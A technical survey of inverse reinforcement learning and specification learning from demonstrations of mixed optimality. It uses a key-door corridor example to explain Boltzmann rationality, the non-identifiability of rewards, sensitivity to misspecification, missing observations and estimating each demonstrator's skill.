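# Learning reward functions and specifications from demonstrations of mixed optimality

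## Inferring rewards and task specifications from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goal of recorded behaviour and expressing it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Specification mining, a neighbouring field, also starts from recorded behaviour but looks for a rule that separates correct executions of a task from incorrect ones.

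Both fields exist because people can do many things that they cannot easily put into a formula. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even a robot that puts a peg into a hole using camera images needs a non-trivial reward function. Examples of good driving, by contrast, are easy to collect, since a car maker can record its customers.

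A demonstration is the record of one attempt at a task, and the demonstrator is the person or program that produced it. The first inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms, which Ng and Russell (2000) described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took optimal behaviour as input. Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, mention robot operators of uneven skill and the human raters who supply training data for language models. The optimal case still needs explaining first, because most methods for imperfect demonstrations modify it.

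### A corridor with a key, a door and a goal

As an example, an agent moves on a one-row grid of four cells. From left to right, they are the key cell, the start cell, the doorway and the goal. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or waits. It picks up the key by stepping onto the key cell, and once it reaches the goal it stays there permanently. The task is to fetch the key, go through the doorway and reach the goal.

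The door in this example has a weak lock. An agent without the key can push through it, but this sets off an alarm that never stops, and the task fails. The agent can take the key route (left, right, right, right) or the shortcut (right, right), but only the key route completes the task.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a situation. It consists of a set of states and actions, a starting state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In the corridor, a state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and whether the alarm is ringing. The reward is 1 for stepping from the doorway to the goal with the key and no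 alarm ringing, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The key route has its only reward on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. The shortcut's return is 0. No policy has a higher return than 0.729, so the key route is optimal.

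The occupancy measure of a policy describes where it spends its time. For each pair of state s and action a it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

These numbers always sum to 1. For the key route, they are 0.1 for the first move, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 for the next three, and the remaining 0.6561 for staying at the goal. The measure is useful because the return is the sum of reward times occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Here that is 0.0729 / 0.1 = 0.729, as before.

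The suboptimality gap is the best achievable expected return minus the demonstrator's return. A demonstrator who waits two steps and then takes the key route earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, which leaves a gap of about 0.139. Kim and colleagues leave out the division by 1 − γ, so on their scale the same gap is 0.0139. This factor is easy to miss when comparing numbers between papers.

### One demonstration, many rewards

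Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function for a Markov decision process (MDP) under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. The learner has the states, the actions, the transition dynamics and some demonstrations, but not the reward.

Suppose the key route is the only demonstration. The reward for reaching the goal fits it. So does a reward of 1 for picking up the key and nothing for anything else, because the key route earns it on the first step and no later choice matters. Any mixture of these two rewards with non-negative weights also fits. A reward of 1 for every action in every state, including the goal, fits as well. The occupancy numbers sum to 1 whatever the agent does, so under this reward every policy has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which makes every policy optimal, including the key route.

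An agent trained on the key-pickup reward has no reason to leave the key cell, and one trained on the constant reward has no reason to do anything in particular. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Among the rewards that fit, they suggested choosing the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. This is sensible, but they acknowledged that it is a heuristic. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that rescaling a reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences between rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited.

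A learner can keep the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward. This set contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations under a stated assumption about their quality, which here is a suboptimality gap of zero. Kim and colleagues remove the ambiguity of scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, but the constant reward still remains in the set.

More data from the same demonstrator in the same environment is not enough to determine the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that even a learner who knows the demonstrator's policy exactly cannot identify the reward, whether the demonstrator is optimal or follows one of the common models of noisy behaviour. This ambiguity matters most when the environment changes, because the main reason to learn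 a reward instead of copying actions is to act well in new environments. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original environment can lead to different behaviour in a new one.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Suppose the demonstrator mistakenly waits once on the start cell before fetching the key. Under strict optimality, the goal reward no longer fits, because waiting delays receiving it. The only rewards that still fit are those under which waiting is exactly as good as setting off, and the simplest of these is the constant reward.

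The usual repair is to assume that the demonstrator chooses partly at random, with better actions more likely. Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, meaning the expected return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. The Boltzmann model of choice is then

Pr(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the choices become perfect. Its inverse is called the temperature.

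Why an exponential? Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a derivation whose first step goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Assume that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is on offer, and that a better action is always more likely. Call this ratio ψ(x), where x is the difference in value. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so

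ψ(x) × ψ(y) = ψ(x + y).

The only increasing functions with this property are ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β > 0. Making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the formula. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two there is nothing to multiply and many other functions would work.

The same formula comes out of an optimisation. Suppose that the demonstrator picks probabilities π(a) to maximise the expected value plus a bonus for randomness, Σ π(a)Q(a) + H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a multiplier μ to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

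Q(a) − (log π(a) + 1)/β − μ = 0.

So log π(a) equals βQ(a) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann model again.

Under this model, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. In the corridor, an agent on the start cell without the key has values of 0.729 for moving left, 0.656 for waiting and 0 for moving right. At β = 5, the model predicts that the agent moves left 58% of the time, waits 40% of the time and takes the fatal step right 1.5% of the time. At β = 20, it moves left 81% of the time, waits 19% of the time and steps right less than one time in a million.

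The derivation does not establish whether people really err in this way, which is an empirical question. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and warns that the assumption about other options fails when some actions are near-copies of each other. In the corridor, for example, adding a second wait button that does exactly what the first one does raises the predicted share of waiting at β = 5 from 40% to 58%, though the task has not changed.

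*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to whole demonstrations. It gives each demonstration a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, then picks the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely. In random environments, a "causal" version of the method corrects a bias towards risky actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses the Boltzmann formula as a likelihood and combines it with a prior over reward functions, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

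Either way, one wait on the start cell makes the goal reward somewhat less likely but does not rule it out. The constant reward also no longer fits as easily. Under it, all actions would be equally common, so a demonstrator who keeps going for the key is evidence against it.

### Tasks that depend on what happened earlier

So far, the state in the corridor example has included the key and the alarm. This gave the learner part of the answer, because whoever chose those variables already knew they mattered. Ramachandran and Amir did something similar in their adventure game experiments, where the state recorded facts such as whether the agent had a key and whether a door was locked. A learner that does not yet know the task may have only the agent's position as its state.

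If the reward depends only on the current cell, no choice of values can make the key route better than every alternative. At best, it ties with the shortcut. Rewarding only the goal favours the shortcut, which arrives two steps sooner and has a return of 0.9, against 0.729 for the key route. Adding a reward on the key cell does not fix this, because the key route visits the start cell twice, going left the first time and right the second. On both visits, the agent can reach the same cells, with the same rewards. If going left is strictly better on the first visit, it is also strictly better on the second, so the agent keeps returning to the key forever. If going right is optimal on the second visit, it was also optimal on the first, so the shortcut is at least as good as the key route.

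This argument depends on the lock being weak. *WFA-IRL* (Wang and Atanasov, 2021) uses a similar task in which the door cannot open without the key, so the environment enforces the order and a reward at the goal is enough.

Specifications handle the general case by describing whole histories. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step. The corridor needs three: *key* (the agent holds the key), *door* (the agent is in the doorway) and *goal* (the agent is on the goal cell). A trace lists the propositions that are true at each step of a demonstration. The key route gives the trace {}, {key}, {key}, {key, door}, {key, goal}, and the shortcut gives {}, {door}, {goal}. A specification is a yes-or-no property of a whole trace.

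Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such properties. To the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) it adds operators over time, among them G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The key-door task is

(¬door U key) ∧ (¬goal U door) ∧ F goal.

Under this specification, the agent must not enter the doorway until it has the key, must not reach the goal until it has been in the doorway, and must eventually reach the goal. The second step of the shortcut breaks the first clause. Some authors prefer operators that refer to past steps. In the notation of *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), the rule about the key would be H(door ⇒ P key), which means that at every step so far, if the agent was in the doorway, it had held the key by then.

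An automaton can express the same task with a finite set of states, moving between them as it reads the trace. Five states are enough for the corridor.

| Automaton state | Next state |
|---|---|
| q₀, no key yet | q₁ on *key*; reject on *door* or *goal* without it; otherwise q₀ |
| q₁, key in hand | q₂ on *door*; reject on *goal* without it; otherwise q₁ |
| q₂, been in the doorway | accept on *goal*; otherwise q₂ |
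| accept | accept |
| reject | reject |

The automaton passes through the states q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, q₂ and accept on the trace of the key route. On the shortcut, it enters the reject state at the doorway and stays there.

A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions pay rewards. Here the move from q₂ to accept pays 1 and every other move pays 0. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, illustrate the idea with an office grid of 12 by 9 cells, where an agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. Arriving at the office is worth 1 or 0 depending on whether the coffee came first, so position cannot determine the reward. Position and machine state together can, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms then work again. In the corridor, the start cell in q₀ and the start cell in q₁ become two different states,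 and going left in one and right in the other is a perfectly ordinary policy. (Wang and Atanasov use a weighted automaton, which gives each trace a score instead of a yes or no.)

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that one could instead put the entire history into the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the history's length. They also show that a learned reward can be fragile. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations of a robot that had to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The learned reward worked on the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the best path under it led through the lava. A specification that forbids lava rules this out, since any trace that touches lava fails. Specifications are also easier to combine, because a trace does two tasks if it satisfies both formulas, whereas the effect of adding two rewards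 depends on their relative scales.

A specification is either satisfied or not, so it cannot directly express a goal like "run as fast as possible". Inferring one is also ambiguous, as in IRL, because a formula that accepts every trace fits any set of demonstrations, much as the constant reward does. Some errors do not affect whether a trace satisfies a specification, but others make the whole trace fail. The demonstrator who waits twice before fetching the key satisfies the formula as fully as the perfect one, while a single step into the doorway without the key violates it.

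Demonstrations of mixed quality contain both sorts of error, often without labels to distinguish them. A learner therefore has to handle demonstrations that are wasteful or wrong, whether by modelling the errors, bounding them or ranking the attempts. The errors can also affect the size of the learned automaton. Five states describe the corridor task exactly, but a learner that treats every slip as part of the task may need many more, and one that sees too little variety may use fewer. Transfer is a further question, since a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) learned from clumsy demonstrators may not explain the behaviour of skilled ones, or the other way round.

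## Kinds of imperfect demonstration, and what behaviour alone cannot separate

A demonstration can fall short of optimal performance for many reasons, and the reason affects what a learner may conclude from it. Eight kinds of imperfection are worth distinguishing.

A random slip is an action the demonstrator did not intend, and it varies from one attempt to the next. A systematic bias pushes every attempt in the same direction. A demonstrator with partial knowledge or skill has some facts wrong or cannot yet carry out the plan, and may improve with practice. A restrictive interface stops a demonstrator who knows what to do from doing it. An outright failure is an attempt that does not complete the task, whatever the cause. A faulty recording misrepresents a performance that may have been perfect. A demonstrator with a different aim or style pursues another reward, or the same reward plus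 a personal preference. A valid but wasteful performance completes the task but collects less reward than it could have.

In the corridor, most of these can either satisfy the specification or break it.

| Kind | A case that satisfies the specification | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Waits once by accident | Steps right by accident before fetching the key |
| Systematic bias | Always puts off starting by two steps | Always heads for the nearby goal, despite knowing the rules |
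| Partial knowledge or skill | Stands still while working out the route | Takes the shortcut, wrongly believing the key is already in a pocket |
| Restrictive interface | The left button responds only to the third press | The left button is dead, so the key is out of reach |
| Outright failure | None, by definition | Fetches the key, then gives up in the doorway |
| Faulty recording | The recorder writes down every step twice | The key sensor is dead, so the key route appears as {}, {}, {}, {door}, {goal} |
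| Different aim or style | Likes to stand still for two steps before setting off | Wants only the key, and stays on the key cell |
| Valid but wasteful | Waits two steps, for a return of 0.590 instead of 0.729 | None, by definition |

The kinds overlap because failure and waste are results and the rest are causes. A slip can lead to failure, and a sticky button can lead to waste. A faulty recording can also make the trace disagree with the performance. The dead key sensor makes a perfect performance look like a violation, and a sensor stuck on *key* would make the shortcut look correct.

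A difference between the demonstrator's body and the learner's causes problems similar to those of a bad interface. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, consider a three-joint robot arm that learns partly from a seven-joint arm. Some movements that are optimal for the seven-joint arm are impossible for the three-joint one, so Cao and Sadigh score each demonstration for feasibility (whether the learner could produce it) as well as optimality.

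The table also shows that different causes can produce the same record. The sequence wait, wait, left, right, right, right could come from a distracted demonstrator, a procrastinator, a sticky button or someone who enjoys standing still. More demonstrations can show whether the waits are regular. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 5, the chance that a demonstrator waits exactly twice and then goes left is about 9%. The chance of ten such starts in a row is less than one in ten billion, so the waits would clearly be regular rather than random. But more demonstrations cannot show whether the demonstrator delays against their own interest or likes to wait.

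### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. They describe a demonstrator by a reward and a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into behaviour. The learner sees only the resulting policy. They assume the learner knows this policy exactly, in every state, along with the environment, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the difficulty.

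1. Any reward fits any policy, given the right planner. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed policy.
2. The learner therefore needs a further principle, and the natural candidate is Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.
3. No fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction.
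4. Several absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, because short instructions suffice to build them from it. In addition, reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible pair gives another pair that fits and is about as complex.
5. The sensible pair, which people would accept as a fair account of what the demonstrator wants and where they go wrong, is more complex than the absurd ones.

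It follows that a preference for simplicity leads to an absurd pair, and that it cannot tell a reward from its opposite.

Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut because they mistakenly believe the key is already in their pocket. At least five pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but believes the key is in the pocket | 1 for completing the task | Fetch the key and complete the task |
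| Plans perfectly | 1 for each action the demonstrator takes, 0 for any other | Take the shortcut |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for each action the demonstrator takes, 0 for any other | Anything except what the demonstrator does |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed routine | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Believes the key is in the pocket, and picks the worst plan | −1 for completing the task | Never complete the task |

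All five predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer does not help distinguish them. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the demonstrator in several environments can narrow down the reward when the planner is known. This may not work when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can fit any behaviour in any environment.

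The first and last rows illustrate the regret (another name for the suboptimality gap) that a machine risks if it cannot tell whether completing the task is worth 1 or −1. Completing the task risks a regret of 0.729, and so does refusing. Tossing a coin is safest, with an expected regret of about 0.365 under either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

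The first four steps are hard to dispute if the programming language is a reasonable one. (A language with a one-letter command for the sensible pair would defeat the argument, but nobody could write such a language without already knowing which pair that was.) The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that a full account of human bias must specify how strongly each bias acts in each case, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that thinkers have looked for a simple recipe for centuries without success.

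These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but so is a human policy, and the pair might still be the shortest way to write that policy down. Similar reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, where a "law" that lists every event also fits the data. The problem of reversed signs, however, does not depend on the fifth step. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its reversal would be only slightly longer and would lead to the opposite recommendation.

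### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about planners and rewards that do not come from the behaviour. They do not conclude that inferring rewards is hopeless. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

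The most common assumption is a fixed planner. The Boltzmann model with β above 0 makes better actions more likely, which excludes planners that pick the worst action or ignore the reward. But it also excludes planners with a false belief about the key. For the demonstrator who takes the shortcut, it therefore rules out the sensible pair and leaves the perfect planner with the odd reward. A constraint on the planner helps only if it is roughly true of the demonstrator.

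Another option is to use evidence beyond the observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls in either case, but examining how she reached the decision could show which explanation is right, because she estimates her odds from the cards in the first and from Bob's behaviour in the second. For a human brain, this requires knowing what its internal signals represent.

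Asking people to compare outcomes is easier. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint that can shrink the feasible reward set. Feedback that the key route is strictly better than the shortcut removes three of the rewards in the table: the one for repeating the demonstrator's actions, the zero reward and the penalty for completing the task. It keeps the sensible reward, but also the penalty for doing what the demonstrator does. An answer is also behaviour, so it only helps if the learner assumes that it is sincere and well informed.

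Having several demonstrators can also help. If ten people want the same thing, and nine take the key route while one takes the shortcut, that person is probably mistaken. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each demonstrator with a true reward shared by all, a personal bias added to that reward, and a personal rationality parameter. The reward and bias affect behaviour only through their sum, so one could add any amount to the shared reward and subtract it from everyone's bias without changing the fit. A mistake that everyone makes therefore looks like part of the goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting reward is not unique.

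When several rewards remain feasible, a learner can still act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest, instead of picking one reward arbitrarily. For example, after a demonstration of the key route, an agent that settles on the key-pickup reward may never leave the key cell, and staying there loses 0.729 if the goal reward is true. The key route loses nothing under either reward. This caution is less useful when the set contains a reward and its opposite, as the coin toss shows.

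### The cost of a wrong model of the demonstrator

Any assumed planner will be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one as a result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order.

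Assuming the wrong rationality parameter β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β times the value, so a learner that assumes twice the true β infers a reward half as large.

A wrong discount factor is a different matter. Take any reward R, attach a number Φ(s) to every state s, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. In the discounted sum, each added γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ of the following step, so R′ and R lead to the same behaviour. A learner who assumes γ = 0.9 has no way to choose between them and may return either. But if the true discount factor is 0.91, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and what remains is a penalty of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at each step. If Φ is 1,000 on the key cell and 0 elsewhere, stepping onto the key cell costs 10, far more than completing the task is worth. Since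 Φ can be as large as one likes, no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can reach at least 0.5, which means that the two rewards are almost unrelated. They prove the same for errors in the assumed transition probabilities.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. In the corridor with β = 5, a reward of 0.001 for completing the task and a penalty of 0.001 both produce nearly random behaviour. The action probabilities on the start cell differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point between the two cases.

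The learner can also go wrong by misjudging which actions were available to the demonstrator. If the left button is dead and the learner does not know it, a demonstrator who stands still will seem to have no interest in the key. Skalse and Abate mention work by Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors are catastrophic in some cases. Skalse and Abate also point out that all these problems matter more when the aim is to learn what someone wants than when it is only to copy what they do.

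These results are about worst cases over all possible rewards, and a learner that considers only a few simple rewards may never meet them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look at both sides. They first prove that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model and still lead it to a very wrong reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which would be a strange coincidence in practice. They then prove a reassuring bound. If θ is the vector of numbers that defines the reward, then

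expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the demonstrator and the model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of θ, and c measures how strongly it curves. For a wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most

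2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With three actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this bound is about 6.7. It is loose, because a model could meet it while giving a probability of only 1 in 750 to the action the demonstrator always chooses.

In the experiments, by contrast, the error in the learned reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator, with no sudden jumps. Simulated demonstrators in three grid worlds were short-sighted or overestimated their control. Those in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, misjudged the physics or were still learning. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad.

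Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that nobody knows how often the concavity condition holds. They add that the ordinary distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they lead to the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues' experiments are similarly limited. The unknown part of the reward was always a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not include a term like Φ. Their results are therefore encouraging when the designer knows the form of the reward and only a few numbers are missing, but they do not show that a flexible reward, such as a neural network, is equally safe.

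In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) find that assuming Boltzmann choice for a demonstrator with a different irrationality made inference far worse in random decision problems and a driving environment. But in many cases, getting the type of irrationality right was enough. A learner that correctly modelled the demonstrator as short-sighted, but to the wrong degree, still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice.

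More surprisingly, they found that a demonstrator with a known irrationality can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. In the corridor, for example, a perfect demonstrator always goes left from the start cell, which shows that left is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 5 goes left 58% of the time and waits 40% of the time. Given β, a learner can calculate that waiting is worth about ln(58/40)/5 ≈ 0.074 less than going left, close to the true difference of 0.073. A learner can use mistakes this way only if it has a correct model of how the demonstrator makes them, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it cannot get this model from behaviour alone.

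### When the record omits what the demonstrator saw

Even a correct planner can give a wrong answer if the record is incomplete. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor has a key in their pocket on some days, but the recorder only logs keys picked up from the key cell. On those days the shortcut is the right choice, but in the record it looks like the mistake of someone who wrongly believed they had the key.

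Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of cases, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are poor. It is equally possible that every decision was right. The data fit both explanations, so the choice between them depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

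Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing for their actions to look optimal. Their method works in two phases. The first fits a single reward to all the recorded data with maximum causal entropy IRL. The second freezes this reward and gives each demonstration n its own adjustment,

reward for demonstration n = shared reward(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) × zₙ(k, a),

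where x is the recorded observation and a the action. Each μₖ is a point in the space of observations, and κ is close to 1 near that point and falls towards 0 further away. The numbers zₙ(k, a) therefore raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions. A penalty keeps them small, and their total absolute size, averaged over demonstrations, is the measure of missing information. Because the shared reward is frozen, the adjustments explain only what the recorded data cannot. Their size is meaningful because the formula multiplies them only by κ, which never exceeds 1, so the method cannot shrink z by enlarging some other factor.

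The method was tested on navigation tasks with a hidden variable that determines whether to turn left or right, on a simulator of brain tumour treatment, and on records of 1,684 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure. Accuracy is the share of the demonstrators' actions that the model predicts correctly, measured for navigation only in the regions where the hidden variable matters.

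| Data | What the learner sees | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
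| Tumour simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The gains in accuracy mean little by themselves, because a separate adjustment for each demonstration could fit almost any irregularity. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. Two choices that depend on the same hidden fact need about as much adjustment as a single choice, while two independent choices need more than twice as much. In the hospital data, adding variables that hardly predict treatment left the size of the adjustments almost unchanged, while adding the informative variables more than halved it.

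With every recorded variable included, the hospital data still need an adjustment of 5.63. This may reflect things that clinicians saw at the bedside but nobody recorded. But clinicians who make mistakes, or who differ in their habits or aims, would also produce a positive number, and the method cannot distinguish these causes. The number estimates how much the records leave out if the clinicians were near-optimal; otherwise it combines missing information with error.

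## Modelling errors as noise and estimating each demonstrator's skill

The usual way to learn from imperfect demonstrations is to assume the Boltzmann model, which treats every departure from the best action as noise, and look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. The simplest version gives all demonstrators the same rationality parameter β. A richer version estimates a separate β for each demonstrator, and a still richer one also models each demonstrator's own error about what the reward is.

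### One β for everyone

A single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0 is enough to show how these versions behave. Let Δ be the reward of the better action minus the reward of the other, so that the true Δ is 1. The Boltzmann model then becomes

Pr(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

An expert with β = 3 picks the better action 95% of the time, and a novice with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

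The learner sees only the choices. If a share p of them went to the better action and the model predicts a share q, the log-likelihood per choice is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, so the best fit satisfies

βΔ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If the expert and the novice contribute equally many choices, the pooled share is 79% and the log-odds are 1.31. A learner that assumes β = 1 therefore infers a Δ of 1.31, which is the wrong size but still ranks the actions correctly. Pooling preserves the ranking within any one decision as long as all demonstrators share the reward and have a β above 0, because each then favours the better action.

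The equation determines only the product of β and Δ, so a careful person with little at stake looks the same as a careless one with a lot at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves the same for two-player zero-sum games and resolves the ambiguity by assuming a length for the vector of reward weights. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the weights keep the right proportions. In simulated games, these proportions stayed accurate even when the assumed length was ten times too large or too small.

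With only one β, the missing scale does little harm, since a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It does harm when a single β is fitted to people of different skill who faced different decisions. Suppose that only the expert faced decision A, with Δ = 1, and only the novice faced decision B, with Δ = 2, and that their log-odds are 3 and 1. A learner with a single β concludes that A matters three times as much as B, when it actually matters half as much. An agent trained on this reward would accept a mistake on B to get A right.

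### A separate β for each demonstrator

The next version gives demonstrator i their own βᵢ and keeps one shared Δ. The learner maximises the sum of all demonstrators' log-likelihoods jointly over Δ and every βᵢ. For the expert and the novice in the first example, the best fit is β₁Δ = 3 and β₂Δ = 0.5. These values imply that the expert is six times as rational as the novice, and setting Δ to 1 gives the correct β for each.

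Estimating a separate β for each demonstrator also gives some protection against demonstrators who are wrong rather than noisy. Suppose the other demonstrators are biased novices who pick the better action only 20% of the time, perhaps because they share a false belief. If Δ is positive, no β above 0 can produce this behaviour, so the closest fit for the novices is β = 0, which is a coin toss. If Δ is negative, the model fits the novices perfectly but has to treat the expert as tossing a coin. The learner chooses the sign with the higher likelihood. The table gives the average log-likelihood when each demonstrator makes one choice.

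| Demonstrators | Pooled share of better choices | Order inferred with one β | Log-likelihood, true order | Log-likelihood, reversed order | Order inferred with separate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and 1 biased novice | 58% | Right | −0.88 | −1.19 | Right |
| Expert and 2 biased novices | 45% | Reversed | −1.58 | −1.69 | Right |
| Expert and 3 biased novices | 39% | Reversed | −2.27 | −2.19 | Reversed |

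With two biased novices, pooling the demonstrations reverses the order, but fitting a separate value for each demonstrator keeps it correct, because the expert chooses much more consistently than they do. With three, both methods reverse the order, and the model treats the only competent person as random. Consistency is a poor sign of being right, though. If the novices made their mistake as consistently as the expert chooses well, two of them would be enough to outweigh the expert.

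*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a person's skill as a vector of rationality parameters rather than a single number, with one entry for each feature of the task, since people attend to some features and neglect others. When the robot asks for new demonstrations about particular features, the method assigns those features a high β and the others a low one for the new demonstrations, so the learner does not have to infer these values from behaviour. The original and new demonstrations share the same reward weights.

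An earlier method let skill vary with the situation. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which learns a policy and no reward. It assumes that demonstrator i follows the optimal policy with probability ρᵢ(s) in state s and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random:

Pr(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

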